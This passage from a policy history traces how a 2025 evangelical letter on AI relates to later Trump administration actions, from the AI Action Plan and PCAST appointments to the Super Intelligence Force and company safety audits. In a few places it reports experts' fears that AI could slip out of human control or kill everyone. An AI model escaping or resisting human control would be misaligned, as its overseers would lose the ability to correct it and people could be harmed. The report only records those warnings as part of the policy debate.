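Moore now supported binding rules and offences punishable by prison, ten months after asking for a council that could only give advice. The drug comparison also resembles the "FDA for AI" that Sacks warned against. Moore's fellow endorsers had changed too, and now included Bannon, Susan Rice (Obama's national security adviser) and the American Federation of Teachers. In the launch announcement, Toscano accused Silicon Valley "and the federal government" of a project to supplant the human person, a much more critical stance than hailing Trump as the AI President. Moore did not say this himself, and the announcement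 does not quote him, so his reasons for endorsing the declaration can only be guessed at.

Rodriguez does not seem to have followed Moore. He was not on the declaration's list of endorsers as of May 2026, or among the religious leaders FLI singled out in October 2025, though he could still be one of the October statement's more than one thousand signatories. At least nine people who signed the November letter to Congress, including Kim and Toscano, also endorsed the declaration. Judging by these endorsements, by 2026 Moore had more in common on AI with that coalition than with Rodriguez, his partner on the May letter.

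### What ordinary evangelicals think

Polls give little evidence of whether evangelicals agree with any of these leaders, because those about superintelligence mostly report on Americans in general. In FLI's October 2025 survey, 30 percent of US adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34 percent wanted it developed only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Five percent supported the current unregulated development, from which Max Tegmark of FLI concluded that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because people outside the 5 percent could want both regulation and a race.

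Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the best poll of evangelicals on AI, surveyed 1,200 American Protestants who attended church at least monthly, in September 2025. Respondents were counted as holding evangelical beliefs if they strongly agreed with four statements about the Bible, evangelism, the cross and salvation. Of this group, 67 percent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 55 percent of the other churchgoers. But someone who dislikes computer-written sermons would give the same answer as someone who fears uncontrollable machines. The survey had no questions about regulation, Trump or superintelligence, and because it was done only once, after the letter, it cannot show whether the letter changed anyone's mind.

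Churchgoers were also divided on whether they would value a sermon on applying biblical principles to AI, with about 42 percent saying they would and 43 percent saying they would not. Christianity Today (2026) noted that interest was highest among people under 50.

A survey by the Christian polling firm Barna suggests that pastors may not speak for their congregations on AI. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports that more than half of practising Christians said they would trust AI to help them find meaning or purpose and build relationships, and that they trusted it more than their pastors did. Practising Christians are a broader group than evangelicals, but if the same gap exists among evangelicals, the ministers who write to presidents and to Congress are more worried about AI than their congregations are.

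## What the government did afterwards

No one in the Trump administration is known to have replied to the letter. Over the next eighteen months the government took up some of the signatories' worries, mostly under pressure from other people.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | Public comments on the AI Action Plan close |
| 21 May 2025 | Moore and Rodriguez release the letter |
| 22 May 2025 | The House passes a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
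| 1 July 2025 | The Senate removes the moratorium |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, 63 days after the letter |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws |
| March 2026 | Trump names the first members of his science and technology council |
| 14 September 2026 | Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
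| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump tells foreign leaders that he opposes "robust regulation" |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House announces deadlines for company safety teams and outside auditors |

### Did the letter reach the White House?

The letter probably reached the administration, but nobody has confirmed this. Perrigo and The Christian Post gave different delivery dates, and neither reported that an official had received it. Rodriguez had prayed with Trump in the Oval Office two months earlier, so he or Moore could easily have given an aide a copy, or discussed the letter with one, without any public record.

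White House files might settle the matter, but under the Presidential Records Act the public cannot request a president's papers until five years after he leaves office, which in this case means January 2034. If an aide forwarded the letter to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helped prepare the AI Action Plan, a researcher could request that copy now, because the office is subject to the Freedom of Information Act.

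Trump's advisers sometimes answer religious leaders on AI. In May 2026 David Sacks responded on X to *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, according to MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Warns Against Big Government Control Over AI* (2026). He praised the pope's focus on human dignity, then asked how anyone would stop a government with sweeping power over AI from using it to censor and surveil its citizens. That objection hardly applies to an advisory council. His response is also no evidence that he read the evangelical leaders' letter, since an encyclical is much harder to ignore than an open letter.

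### The moratorium vote

The House passed its budget bill by a single vote the day after the letter came out. The bill would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The timing was a coincidence, since a House committee had approved the moratorium the week before, and the signatories had not mentioned state laws.

Some Senate Republicans objected to the moratorium because they thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and some because they feared it would put popular internet grants at risk, as Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) explained. Governors objected too, as did parents whose children had died as a result of online harms. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the commerce committee, negotiated a weaker version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she withdrew from the deal. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then proposed removing the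 moratorium. Cantwell argued that Congress should not "run over good state consumer protection laws", as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

The 99 votes to remove the moratorium overstate the opposition to it, because some senators who had wanted it the day before, including Cruz, voted to take it out once the compromise had collapsed. The rest of the bill passed the Senate 51–50 and the House 218–214, and Trump signed it on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

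Trump seems to have been on the losing side of the vote. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reported that, according to Cruz, the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" the night before. This is Cruz's account of a private conversation, but it fits everything Trump did about state laws afterwards. The vote was a success for many opponents, including the faith leaders who had written to Congress in June, but it is not a sign that the May letter had changed the president's mind.

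### The AI Action Plan and the letter's requests

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a 23-page list of policies for federal agencies, signed by Sacks, Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio. Its title begins "Winning the Race", and the signatories of the letter agreed with the administration on the need to win. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described the plan as a green light for the industry to move as fast as it wanted in the name of global competition.

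The plan does not include the council. It does recommend a council of federal agencies' chief AI officers to coordinate the government's own use of AI, and meetings at least twice a year at which agencies and researchers would compare methods of testing AI. Both are for specialists and deal with how to use or measure AI, whereas the signatories wanted people who would ask what AI should do.

America's AI Action Plan gives no role to people of faith or ethicists, and the words "religion", "faith", "ethics" and "dignity" do not appear in it. The plan does promise "human flourishing", and it takes moral positions of its own, such as that AI should protect free speech, reflect American values and be free of "ideological bias". It calls for the government to buy language models only from developers who keep such bias out. It does not propose asking anyone outside government and industry what American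 values require.

The plan comes much closer to the letter on hostile users. The signatories had hoped that the country was doing everything necessary to stop them, and the administration now proposed to:

- test the most powerful models, together with their developers, for help they might give with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons;
- require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers;
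- set up a centre for sharing warnings about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure;
- tighten export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

America's AI Action Plan partly addresses the letter's concern about machines that nobody can control. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. The programme would cover interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control, and robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail. Altman had proposed this kind of spending on safety research in 2015, but the signatories had overlooked it.

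However, the plan's stated reason for trying to understand AI systems better is to use them more in defence and other work where lives are at stake, which is hard when they are unpredictable. Nothing in the plan would stop a company from building a machine it could not control, and the decision to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is left "fundamentally up to the developer". A company cannot take weights back once it has published them. The plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, an omission that Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) criticised a week after the plan's release.

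The administration also promised that AI would complement people's work, not replace it, and proposed retraining for those who lost their jobs and a research hub to study the labour market. The plan does not address the signatories' more distant fear of a world in which nobody needs to work.

### Why the similarities do not show influence

The measures against misuse would probably have been in the plan even if Moore and Rodriguez had never written their letter. The government had asked for ideas in February 2025, and the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) already listed risks, cybersecurity, national security and the explainability of AI outputs among the possible topics. The deadline for comments passed 67 days before the letter appeared. The government received more than 10,000 comments, according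 to R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*.

Some of those who commented had a better claim to influence. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of praise released the next day, the AI company Anthropic and a trade association of wholesalers each pointed out that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. Both had an interest in looking influential, but they had sent detailed proposals through the official channel and on time. The DNA screening rule has an even clearer origin, because Trump had required stricter screening in a 5 May order on the safety of biological research.

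Officials were still writing the plan in June, so one of them could have read the letter and strengthened a passage. The best evidence of that would be a provision that few others had requested. The signatories' most distinctive request was for a council that included people of faith and ethicists, and the plan doesn't propose one.

### The councils Trump already had

The signatories had offered Trump the easier option of giving the task to an existing body. The obvious candidate was the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Trump had re-established it in January 2025 but named no members for more than a year, so when the letter arrived he could have given a minister or an ethicist a seat without removing anyone.

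Trump appointed 13 people to the President's Council of Advisors in March 2026, with Sacks and Kratsios as co-chairs. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Sergey Brin of Google and the investor Marc Andreessen, among others. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), several more run or have run companies in computing, chips, nuclear power, fusion and farming technology. The main exception is John Martinis, a Nobel prize-winning physicist. None of the 13 is a member of the clergy or a professional ethicist. Chow reported that Andreessen had posted a meme in November 2025 that appeared to mock Pope Leo over a post about AI.

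According to Fortune's *Trump appoints Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (2026), the council's announced focus includes the American workforce and "ensuring all Americans thrive", and it can have up to 24 members. Trump could still add the kind of people the signatories had in mind. But the members named so far are mostly executives and investors with large stakes in AI or related industries, and the signatories had asked for advisers whose main concern was not commercial.

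A seat might not have given much influence anyway, because by June 2026 the people shaping AI policy were mostly inside the government. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as continuing Sacks's work, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as clashing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over how to respond to AI.

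The White House Faith Office, led by the pastor Paula White, who had not signed the letter, exists to consult religious leaders. Trump's February 2025 order creating it lists subjects such as marriage, religious liberty, education, addiction and adoption, but not technology. The list is broad enough for the office to discuss AI under other headings, and it may have done so in private. Trump was clearly willing to take formal advice from clergy, but on religious freedom. On 1 May 2025, three weeks before the letter, he had given Cardinal Timothy Dolan and the evangelist Franklin Graham seats on a Religious Liberty Commission.

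On 4 October 2026, more than sixteen months after the letter, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. This was the closest the government came to what the signatories wanted. Clayton also took over Sacks's informal title of AI czar, according to Riley's *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump said the task force would reach out to religious organisations, along with consumers, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

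Clergy are now mentioned in the government's main AI initiative, which they were not in 2025. But reaching out to them could mean anything from regular hearings to a single phone call, and it is unclear whether the Force itself includes any clerics or ethicists. The choice of an intelligence chief to run it also suggests that security will come first, although Moore had wanted a group with a different main goal.

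### From the preemption order to the White House Accord

The administration kept trying to limit state AI laws after the Senate vote. Its AI Action Plan asked agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, but said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" laws. Congress then left preemption out of the annual defence bill as well, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.

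A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would do so. The bill was to exempt state child safety laws, which addressed a concern religious leaders had raised that year. However, Cruz's failed compromise with Blackburn had included a similar exemption, and many secular groups also wanted one.

Pressure for federal rules grew in 2026, including from Trump's own supporters. In May more than 60 of them, including Steve Bannon, asked him to require government testing and approval of the most powerful models before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* reported that most of the White House still favoured light regulation, but was weighing several ways to do more as stronger models arrived. One signatory, Brendan Steinhauser, had praised the evangelical letter a year earlier, and the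 new request went far beyond the one in that letter. Trump had just discussed AI with Chinese president Xi Jinping and said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and predicted that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. His former colleague Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats*). The Associated Press reported that he also called fears of AI destroying humanity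 a "hoax" that day.

The signatories had also looked to the president to guide AI, and had told him that God put him in office to do so. But they thought he would need advice, while Trump, in this post, saw no need for any safeguard other than the president. He also insisted that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The signatories had likewise written "We must win", but with the condition, missing from Trump's post, that victory must not come at any cost.

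Fifteen days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the industry. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The Accord therefore covers ordinary chatbots as well as the smarter-than-human machines in the letter. Its commitments are voluntary, although Trump's supporters had told him in May that they could not trust the companies to police themselves. The Christian broadcaster CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI* (2026) linked the meeting to new concerns about AI.

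In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The two remarks are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary. On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

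The government has moved towards the letter's concerns. In May 2025 many White House advisers dismissed the idea that people could lose control of AI, and by December 2026 the president was asking companies to let outsiders check their safety work. Audits could also do more than an advisory council to reveal a dangerous system, provided the auditors see models before release and can report what they find. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and the signatories wanted people without commercial motives involved.

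Press accounts attribute the change to more immediate causes than a letter from sixteen months earlier, namely stronger models, the warnings from Anthropic's staff and the revolt among Trump's supporters. Even the Force's outreach to religious organisations may have had other causes, since the pope, the faith coalition in Congress and Moore's later allies had all spoken about AI by then. The administration's minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and Clayton has not said whether any religious organisation will help write them.
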